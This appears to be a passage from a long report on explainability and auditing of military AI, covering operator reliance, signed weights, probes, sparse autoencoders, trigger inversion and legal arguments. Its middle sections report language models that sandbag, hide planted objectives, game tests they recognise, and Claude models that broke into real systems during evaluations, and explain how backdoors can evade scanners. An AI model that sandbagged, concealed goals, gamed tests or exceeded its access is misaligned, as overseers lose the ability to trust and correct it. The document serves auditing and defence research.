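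They also made the test harder than many real ones. They chose alerts so that the AI's confidence didn't predict whether it was right, and included some confident mistakes and some low-confidence correct answers. A confidence figure that tracked accuracy might have helped participants more than the explanations did. They propose slowing people down when the model's confidence is low, for example by making them match the AI's claim to a trend in the charts before they approve a countermeasure, but this wouldn't address the confident mistakes.

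*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* suggests why explanations can both reduce and increase bad reliance on an AI. Explanations directly reduced how often the AI's advice made a decision worse. But they also made the AI seem more competent and led participants to place more of the responsibility on it, and both effects increased bad reliance. Explanations had no comparable effect on how often advice made a decision better. The shift of responsibility matters a good deal in a targeting cell, where the law and the chain of command hold a person responsible.

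An explanation helps an operator catch an error only if it looks different when the system is wrong. The feature scores for the plywood truck don't help, because they are identical to those for a real truck. A saliency map that highlights the trees behind the truck does help, if the map is faithful and the operator knows that trees shouldn't matter. A recent photograph showing a playground outside a supposed barracks makes the error easy to spot. Fluent text tends not to help, because a language model can write an equally smooth paragraph for a right answer and a wrong one.

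Operators can also learn which explanations to distrust, but only if they find out how their decisions turned out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone, and that the losses came in decision-making tasks. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answer after each case.

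They measured the result of working together as a difference from the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

| Explanations shown | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback on the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The loss without feedback is fairly well established, with 148 results behind it. The gain with feedback is less certain because it rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the experiments may explain the difference. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations, which fits the idea that people use it to learn how to recognize a trustworthy explanation.

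Operators in war get poor feedback on their decisions. An operator who approves a strike on a truck may never learn what it was carrying, and one who rejects a correct warning may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Armies could give better feedback in training by replaying old footage with known answers, including cases where the system was wrong. This would teach operators to recognise mistakes the trainers already knew about, but it would help little against a trigger nobody had seen before.

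## What an audit of a model can detect

An auditor has a better chance than an operator of finding a fault or a backdoor, because the operator has one screen and perhaps a minute, while the auditor may have weeks, thousands of test inputs and the model's weights. But people use "audit" to mean four different checks, and a model that passes one may still fail the others.

| Audit | Question | What the auditor needs | What a good result leaves open |
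| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | Is this the approved model, and what changed? | Signatures, training records, earlier versions | Whether the approved model was sound |
| Behaviour | What does the model do under test? | The running model and inputs with known answers | Inputs outside the test |
| Internals | What computation causes the output? | Weights and activations | Mechanisms the auditor didn't think to look for |
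| Decision records | What happened in this case? | Logs of inputs, outputs and human actions | Whatever the logs omit |

In the case of the truck that scored 0.91, an auditor of provenance would check that the drone carried the approved model file. An auditor of behaviour would run thousands of other truck pictures through the model. An auditor of the internals would look for the units that respond to a gun mount, and an auditor of the records would retrieve the frame, its score and the record of what the operator did next.

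### Signed weights and comparisons between versions

Developers can sign a model as they sign a software update. They compute a checksum of the weights file and combine it with a secret key to make a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. Verification fails if the weights have changed since signing. A checksum alone protects less, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the checksum stored beside it.

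Like a checksum, a signature can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model. If 250 poisoned documents entered the training data in March and the developer signed the finished model in June, the signature will be valid whenever anyone checks it.

DARPA's AI Forge agenda, published in June 2026, lists provenance among the things the military still lacks. Before deployment, officials need to know exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version. They also need to know which parts AI wrote, because AI agents now produce code and training data for other models. Besides signatures, DARPA proposes secure registries, reproducible training, and "diff testing" between versions.

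If training is reproducible, a second team can repeat it from the recorded data and code and check that the same weights come out. This would expose a developer who had altered the weights after training, but not poisoned data, because the second team would train the same backdoor into its own copy.

Diff testing, named after the tool that lists the lines a programmer has changed, compares the outputs of two versions of a model on the same inputs. Auditors compare outputs rather than weights because retraining changes nearly all the weights. If the old and new versions of a detector disagree on 400 of 50,000 stored frames, a person can review those 400. Like other tests, the comparison can miss a rare trigger, and it will always miss a backdoor that both versions share.

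Auditors can also compare activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which Julian Minder and others had a language model compare another model's activations before and after further training on a narrow subject. The first model inferred the subject significantly more accurately this way than by questioning the second. An army could try this on a contractor's adaptation of an open model, because it can download the original. It would probably learn less from comparing two versions of Claude Gov, which Anthropic trains separately, because many of the differences would be innocent.

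### Reading the activations

DARPA says that most current ways of interpreting a model reveal only that some feature mattered. Operators need to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set a similar standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say that understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They think the field still has considerable progress to make. Auditors currently have three main tools, only one of which tests causes.

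A *linear probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the truck network registers gun mounts. The auditor collects pictures with and without them, runs each through the network, and saves the activations of one layer. Training then finds weights v and a constant c that separate the two groups:

probe score = 1/(1 + e^−(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ + c))

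The h's are the saved activations. With three activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 1.4, probe weights of 1.0, −2.0 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.6, the total is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. The auditor then tests the probe on pictures that were not used to train it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* that the probe's success on these pictures shows how well the layer encodes the property.

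Probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Probes also depend on well-chosen examples. If every gun mount in the examples was on a sand-coloured truck, the probe may have learned to detect the colour instead of the gun mount.

The best-known success with probes came in April 2024, when researchers at Anthropic tried them on the company's backdoored sleeper-agent models. They recorded a model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a probe. The probe, which could be built without knowing the trigger, separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

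This is encouraging, but the probe reacts only when the trigger is in the model's input, so it could work as an alarm during operations but can't rule out a backdoor beforehand. Anthropic also planted these backdoors itself, and an enemy's might leave a less clear sign. An image classifier can't be asked whether it is doing something dangerous, so a probe for one would have to be built another way.

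The *sparse autoencoder* deals with a different problem, which is that single units are misleading. Researchers who studied them one at a time found that many respond to several unrelated things, so a unit that activates for wheels might also activate for clock faces. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one input:

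f = max(0, Eh + b)
ĥ = Df + d
Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here h is the list of activations, f is the list of features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from f. Training adjusts the numbers in E, D, b and d. The first part of the last line penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For example, 4,000 activations might become 60,000 features, with only 50 above zero for a given picture.

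The auditor then gathers the inputs that most activate one feature and uses them to guess a name for it, such as "wheel". The reconstruction is imperfect, and a trigger's effect could lie in the part it leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods of splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations.

To test causes, an auditor has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. The standard method is *activation patching*, which takes three runs:

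1. In the clean run, the network sees the truck and gives it 0.91. The auditor saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network sees the same frame with the truck blurred, and the score falls to 0.12.
3. In the patched run, the network sees the blurred frame again, but the auditor sets one group of units to the values saved from the clean run. The score comes out at 0.75.

The patch restored about 80 per cent of what the blurring removed, (0.75 − 0.12) ÷ (0.91 − 0.12), so those units carry much of the relevant information.

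This is slow because the auditor has to replace components one at a time. In a network of 50 layers with 4,000 units each, testing every unit once takes 200,000 runs for a single pair of pictures. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that researchers have questioned how faithful the resulting interpretations are. One difficulty is that two groups of units may carry the same signal. An auditor who switches one group off may then see no change and wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

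An auditor could use patching to trace how a backdoor works by comparing a picture that has the trigger with one that doesn't. This only works if the auditor already has a picture with the trigger.

### Searching for a planted trigger

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, tried to find triggers without any such picture. It concentrated on finished models, because buyers often can't see the training data. The programme's test teams planted backdoors in models, and research teams competed to identify which models had them. Reese and colleagues report that two approaches emerged.

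Weight analysis software looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set of similar models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of tampering become too faint to detect. An army buying one large model from one supplier would therefore be poorly placed to use this method.

Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. It resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a patch on the picture. In a simple version, software chooses the patch p that minimises

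average of L(F(x + p), t) + λ × size of p

The software searches for a small patch that, when added to a set of ordinary pictures, makes the network give them all the label under suspicion. It repeats this search for every label. Suppose most labels need a patch covering a fifth of the picture, but a patch the size of a Post-it note makes the network label any picture "civilian bus". The auditor then has reason to suspect tampering with that label, though the weakness may be a natural trojan that no enemy planted.

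Detection methods that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. In a picture, software can change a patch slightly and check whether the error falls, but text comes in separate pieces with nothing in between. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 pieces, there are 10²⁵ possible five-piece phrases, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. An attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, instead of a phrase.

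### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good scanner would mostly flag clean models, because tampering is presumably rare. Suppose that attackers have tampered with 1 model in 200, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of those models but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean ones. Out of 20,000 models:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered with | 90 | 10 | 100 |
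| Clean | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 flagged models, about 8 per cent, have been tampered with, so a flag would be poor grounds for accusing a supplier. It might still be a good reason to choose a different model if an equally good one is available, since rejecting every flagged model would cut the risk of tampering from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,900.

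A second scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 tampered models and about 50 of the 995 clean models that the first flagged by mistake, so 62 per cent of the models flagged by both would have been tampered with. But the mistakes are probably related, because a clean model with a natural trojan may set off both scanners.

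The 90 per cent figure is also too high if it comes from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, because an enemy who can get hold of the scanner can keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner misses it.

### Blind auditing games

Auditing games test both auditors and their tools. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game with a language model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its own training and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies.

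An army that buys access to a model through an interface has the same kind of access as the team that lost the auditing game. Auditors with the training data had a large advantage because they could search it for the source of the behaviour, but few suppliers will hand it over. The game tested only one model, which did have a flaw, so it could not show how often auditors would report a flaw in a model that had none.

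*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a red team prepared five language models. Two "sandbagged", meaning that they performed below their real ability in some tests unless a password appeared. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The blue team of three or four people did not know how any particular model had been prepared. It had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

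| | Access | Models judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | Training as well | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them. The sandbaggers were hard to identify from their answers because the red team had trained them to imitate a genuinely weaker model.

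One technique, training on a single correct answer to a test question, did restore full performance in every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An army could still use the technique to restore a suspected sandbagger's performance without settling whether the suspicion was right. This doesn't carry over to backdoors in general, since the backdoored traffic-sign network still responded to its trigger after retraining.

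Five models and one blue team are too few to give reliable error rates. Sheshadri and colleagues got a larger sample by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which might worry an intelligence agency that reads AI-written summaries. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as a success.

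| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5 |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2 |
| Many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9 |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools rely on many prompts written by a second AI and don't use the model's activations. But they need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives, so an auditor should ask for that control even if a supplier won't release the weights.

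Tools that examined or changed a model's activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but did slightly worse than plain chat on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, though they helped with a model that was quietly biased against AI regulation. The agent identified that bias in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. With each of three other tools, it did so in 14 or 15 runs.

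An auditor can also have the evidence and fail to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. DARPA wants automated interpretability because experts can't examine every model by hand, and warns that software may produce fluent but unfaithful accounts. The audit results suggest the software must also get much better at choosing what to investigate.

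Researchers had planted the behaviour in all of these tests, from the sleeper agents to TrojAI. Sheshadri and colleagues think such narrow additions may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely during training. Because all 56 of their models had a planted behaviour, there is no false-alarm rate to go with the success rates, and a calculation like the one with 20,000 models needs both.

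### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural audit assumes that the model will act in the field as it did in testing. This assumption fails if the model behaves well only during tests, which amounts to having a backdoor triggered by real use. DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and game the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

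An attacker could make an image classifier behave differently in the laboratory and in the field, even though the classifier cannot detect that it is being tested. The attacker would tie a backdoor to something that differs between the two settings, such as the noise from a particular drone's camera.

A model can also do harm when it wrongly believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An army that trains an agent in simulated attacks should worry that the agent might mistake a real target for a simulated one.

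DARPA's answer is to use tests that keep changing and that disturb the system partway through. Armies can also run a new model silently alongside real operations and compare its output with what people decided. Because the inputs are real, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. But this takes time, and if an enemy is saving its trigger for a war, months of peacetime running won't reveal it.

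### An outside review with limited evidence

Few armies will run all these tests themselves, and many will rely on what a supplier or a third party reports. A review of Anthropic's risk report shows how little an outsider may have to go on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published it on 14 August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low in February to low. (Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend.)

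In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says its changes after Anthropic's feedback were minor and did not affect its conclusions. For METR's March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had supplied an unredacted report and other materials.

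Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

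METR audited Anthropic's argument by checking whether the evidence supported the conclusion. It didn't examine the weights, test the models or search the records for this review. A careful reader can still find a good deal this way, such as a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities and so may not hold for the next model. But a reader can't discover a fault that the developer missed or left out. For a military buyer, the most relevant part of Anthropic's report is probably its claim that the risk from *deliberately engineered* misalignment is low. The report covers that claim on a single page of a section more than 60 pages long.

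METR expects different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. A defence ministry could require such access in a contract, along with a right to publish the findings, or at least report them to a legislature, without the supplier's consent.

### Before fielding, in use and after an incident

Before a model enters service, an auditor can certify that the file is the one the developer signed. The auditor can also put a ceiling on the error rate for conditions like those of the test. If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent test images, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence comes from

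(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 test images, its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. That limit holds only for images drawn from the same conditions as the test, and an enemy can choose others. An auditor can report that a scan for known kinds of trigger found nothing, and can include the scanner's track record. No auditor can honestly certify that a large model has no backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that for some networks even full access would not be enough to rule one out. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks on data and provenance with filtering and monitoring while the model runs.

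Once the model is in use, software can check the signature at every start and a probe can monitor the activations. False alarms quickly become a burden here too. If a drone sends 10,000 frames a day, a probe that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them will interrupt the operator 100 times. Attackers can also adapt, and DARPA expects AI-driven attackers to test a system for weaknesses thousands of times a second.

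If a model keeps learning in the field, it is no longer the model that was audited after its first update. DARPA wants such learning despite the risk, and calls for ways to distinguish a real change in conditions from data poisoned by an enemy and to remove bad data without retraining from scratch. Until those exist, an army could let a copy of the model learn and test the copy before each update, though the model would adapt more slowly.

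To investigate a single strike after an incident, auditors would need records of the input, the exact version of the model, the output, what the operator saw and did, and the date of every database entry involved. In the Minab case, the dates of the database entries would have mattered most. With the input and the version, an investigator can rerun an image classifier and get the same score, which nobody can do with a human analyst's judgement. An agent's actions are harder to reconstruct because it makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory over many steps, and DARPA says that operators still can't trace an agent's failure to its cause.

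An audit can also miss an incident that is in the records if it doesn't search the right ones. Anthropic first looked for break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three. The AI agent that selected those transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

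Searching 9.2 million transcripts by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about 77 working years, so the company used its own model to check the conduct of its own models. That is a reason to let an outsider repeat part of the search.

An attack that used a backdoor would give investigators their first example of the trigger. If a drone failed to see a convoy, they could use the camera frame from that moment to trace the trigger's effect through the network by patching, test other models for the same weakness and train a detector for the pattern. But a drone that transmits only its detections would have sent nothing when it missed the convoy, and the frame may have been lost with the aircraft.

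## Whether military AI must be explainable at all

Auditors cannot certify that a large model has no backdoor, and on-screen explanations often fail to improve decisions. An army could still field an opaque system for other reasons, such as a long record of good results or an operator who knows how it usually behaves. Whether those reasons are good enough depends on what commanders need an explanation for.

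### What a commander has to answer for

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan and order attacks to do "everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules also require feasible precautions. Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza partly on whether they shared a chat group with a militant, as a militant's cousin or landlord might. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it rests on a shared chat group or on evidence a lawyer would accept.

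Commanders also need to know why a system made a mistake to correct it properly. If a system lists a bakery as an arms depot because lorries arrive there at night, a commander who knows this can remove every other target it chose on that basis. If the commander knows only that the system was wrong, he or she has to suspend the whole list or keep using it.

Opacity can also make it hard to assign blame. After a bad strike, the officer can say the system gave no sign of a problem, and the developer can say it passed its tests. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Marijan expects armed forces to adopt mostly voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system but don't fully address accountability.

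In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This test applies to a weapon's effects, so an opaque weapon with well-understood effects might pass it. The Harpy drone might fail, because nobody can be sure at launch which radar it will hit.

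None of these arguments quite requires an explanation of how a neural network works. When a scout reports fighters in a building, the commander asks what the scout saw, not how the scout's brain recognised it. The law likewise requires evidence about the target, which a recent, dated photograph may supply. An explanation of the model's own reasoning matters most when its output is based on an apparent pattern across thousands of signals that no person could check. The commander then has no other evidence, and current explanation methods are least able to help.

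### Wood's case against a requirement

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood has made the most detailed case that soldiers can do without explanations. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and trace faults, but argues that they matter far less to the people who use those systems in combat. Wood assumes that armies act in good faith, set their weapons to err toward missing valid targets rather than hitting wrong ones, and do not let the weapons learn during operations.

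The argument that military AI need not be explainable starts with autonomous weapons that contain no AI. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles select targets mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers have to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, but training can teach them that without teaching them why. This is true of these weapons, but it is weak evidence that the same holds for neural networks.

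Wood's next premise is that most current and near-future military AI is simple enough to be transparent, and that the opaque systems often do harmless work. Wood gives the example of software that flies a fighter in a dogfight, and sees little risk of it hitting the wrong target. The premise is much weaker now than when Wood's article appeared in March 2024, because the Pentagon has since started using language models for intelligence and targeting. The dogfight example also leaves out identification, because someone has to decide that the other aircraft is hostile before the fight starts, and that is the step the Patriot crews got wrong in 2003.

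The premise about unsupervised weapons is much harder to dispute. If nobody is watching a weapon, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. A supporter of the ICRC's position could accept all of this and conclude that armies should not use opaque weapons unsupervised.

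Wood warns that an explanation can mislead a person who does supervise the system. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, software produced heatmaps to explain two labels for one picture of a dog, and the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, and a full one may take more time and technical training than a soldier has. The user studies mostly support Wood here, although source data did help the Israeli participants weigh recommendations more carefully.

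Wood also expects explanations to change how armies staff their systems. Commanders may come to think that anyone can operate an explainable system, or that training on one system carries over to another. The army would then treat explainability as a formality and cut the training that would have made the system safe. Wood offers no evidence that this has happened, but the worry is reasonable in an organisation under pressure to save staff.

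On this view, soldiers instead need to be able to predict a system, and they learn to do so through familiarity with it. Wood's dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six distinguishable ways, and Wood can tell when Buddy has found food. A stranger with a written guide to these sniffs would not know what "faster than usual" looks like. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than Wood does but still be worse at predicting Buddy's behavior.

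Wood ends with the Vincennes shootdown and blames it on failures of teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in Aegis. The official inquiry does not support the claim of overconfidence, since the crew made too little use of the ship's data. The case does support Wood in another way, because engineers could explain Aegis and that did not help Captain Rogers. But the crew did not know where the military transponder code had come from. Telling them would have been a kind of explanation of a single output, and it might have mattered.

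### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that armies pair each opaque system with a dedicated handler, as they do with combat assault dogs. The handler would be present while engineers train the system, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether it is safe to "take off the leash" and could refuse to use the system for a strike. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining.

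The handler is also responsible for what the system does, which is Wood's reply to the responsibility gap. Wood gives explanations a modest role. They might help a handler who already knows the system well, or they might dull the handler's instincts, and Wood thinks only experiments can show which.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and military AI has limits. Unlike a dog, networked software can spread one mistake across many weapons. Their failures may also have different causes, such as fear in a dog and jamming or poisoned data in software. Soldiers may also grow too fond of their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One suggested remedy is to pair the handler with the software and treat the vehicle that carries it as expendable.

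Poisoned data is a bigger problem for the proposal than Wood allows. A handler learns to judge a system through experience, but five years with a drone's recognition software would not prepare its handler for a trigger pattern that the enemy had withheld until the first day of a war. Trying to break the system in training would help only if the handler happened to try that pattern.

Naming a responsible person also does not help that person foresee faults. A court would know whom to question, but it might be unfair to punish a handler for a fault that the developer could not have found either.

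Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, emphasize character more. They argue that an experienced soldier can see when a lawful target should be left alone, and that no one can write this ability down as rules. But they concede that users who cannot know what mistakes an opaque system might make may be unable to set sensible limits on where to use it.

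Their example is a recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone watching the video can see no weapon and decide not to act on the flag. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon that is out of radio contact, nobody can stop it. Good judgment therefore protects people mainly when the human can check something besides the system's output. A soldier of excellent character would have been no more able than anyone else to recognize the school at Minab from an old database label.

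### Trust based on a record

The handler proposal rests on a more general idea, that results can justify trust without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Commanders trust colleagues whose minds they cannot read. Wood sees no reason to withhold trust from a hypothetical opaque system that works as intended in test after test and always holds back when a target is unclear.

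A military AI system's track record is a less reliable guide than aspirin's because an enemy adapts to the system, while a headache does not adapt to aspirin. Bacteria also evolve resistance, which makes an antibiotic's old success rate unreliable, but an enemy adapts on purpose and much faster, as the Russian crews did when they painted stripes on their trucks. The record also applies to only one version of a system. Aspirin was the same molecule in 1970 as in 1900, whereas a new version of a language model is closer to a new drug sold under the old name.

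Even without enemy interference, a system can pass its tests for the wrong reason. CNAS describes software that learned to play a game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The software succeeded every time, but when researchers moved the coin, it still went to the right-hand end. A military test could contain a similar coincidence that nobody notices, such as every enemy vehicle being on a road.

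*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that it never saw in training. Daniels expects most future American operations to take place with poor communications or none. Such tests would catch more coincidences, though testers can only include conditions they have thought of.

Good results can also make people stop checking. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), a US Army War College article, cites John Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because systems that fail more often keep their users alert. Whether that is true depends on how quickly attention falls as reliability rises. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an alert operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of cases end in a mistake. If a better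 system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases but its bored operator catches only 10 per cent of the errors, mistakes rise to 2.7 per cent. A system that is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases would lead to fewer mistakes than either, even if its operator caught none of the errors.

So the paradox holds only over a certain range, and a very accurate system is still safer on average. That average is less reassuring in war, because an enemy who causes errors can cause them in the cases that matter most.

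### Plans that nobody can check in advance

A record is easiest to build where someone can eventually find out the right answer. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Whether a photograph shows a tank is a puzzle, while what the enemy intends to do next month is a mystery. Even in hindsight, people may not be able to tell whether a plan was sound, because the best available plan can fail and a plan that the software based on a coincidence can succeed.

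For mysteries, Pfaff wants armies to ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings, instead of whether a model is reliable. Staff would check three things in every decision cycle: whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly, whether people and software together produce plausible explanations of events, and whether feedback leads them to revise those explanations. If the answers get worse over time, the system no longer fits its surroundings as well as it did.

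The advantage of this idea is that staff officers can use explanation as they already do, to argue about what the enemy is doing, without anyone having to read a model's weights. But Pfaff gives no threshold for a good enough fit, and the biological comparison behind the idea is awkward. Pfaff writes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive, but an army could adapt well by that standard and still strike schools. Fit measures success against the enemy, so a commander has to judge lawfulness separately.

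Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that an AI's best plans will be the hardest to explain. They point to Move 37, which the AI system AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. In Hill and Blair's view, the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less commanders will understand it. They compare the explanations an AI might give to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which is satisfying but untrue. Commanders who insist on understanding a plan may therefore lose to opponents who don't require it.

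One proposal is to have several independently developed AIs work on the same problem. A plan reaches the commander only if the AIs agree, and if they disagree, people step in. This is modeled on field artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations match.

Requiring several AIs to agree would make tampering harder, since an attacker would need to plant compatible backdoors in several products. It would help less against a false database entry that all the AIs read. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument for creativity, because it screens out eccentric but brilliant ideas along with eccentric errors. Hill and Blair's historical example is General Grant's march on Vicksburg in 1863, which General Sherman expected to end in disaster. A rule that required independent advisers to agree would probably have stopped Grant.

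The evidence from games is also weaker than it looks, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, both players see the whole board, and software can play millions of practice games. Nobody can replay a war to find out whether a baffling plan was better than the obvious one. Sherman could at least argue with Grant, and he followed the order because he knew and trusted Grant.

### What the rules demand

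The official texts require less explanation from military AI than either side of this dispute tends to suggest. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable". NATO agreed its own principles in 2021. In 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued instructions based on its principles, JSP 936. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, had nearly 60 supporters by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also quote a May 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons.

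| Text | Operative words | What it mainly requires | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon "traceable" principle | "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | Training and auditable records | Not in this principle |
| Directive 3000.09 | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Records, and staff who can explain the technology | Anti-tamper mechanisms |
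| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Understanding, through reviews and documented sources | NATO's AI strategy separately covers interference and sabotage |
| UK principle behind JSP 936 | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Understanding of systems and their outputs | A separate principle requires systems to be secure |
| Political Declaration | "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" | Training against automation bias, and auditable records | Testing for security |
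| UN draft, May 2025 | "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Measures against over-reliance | The group's 2019 principles mention hacking and data spoofing |

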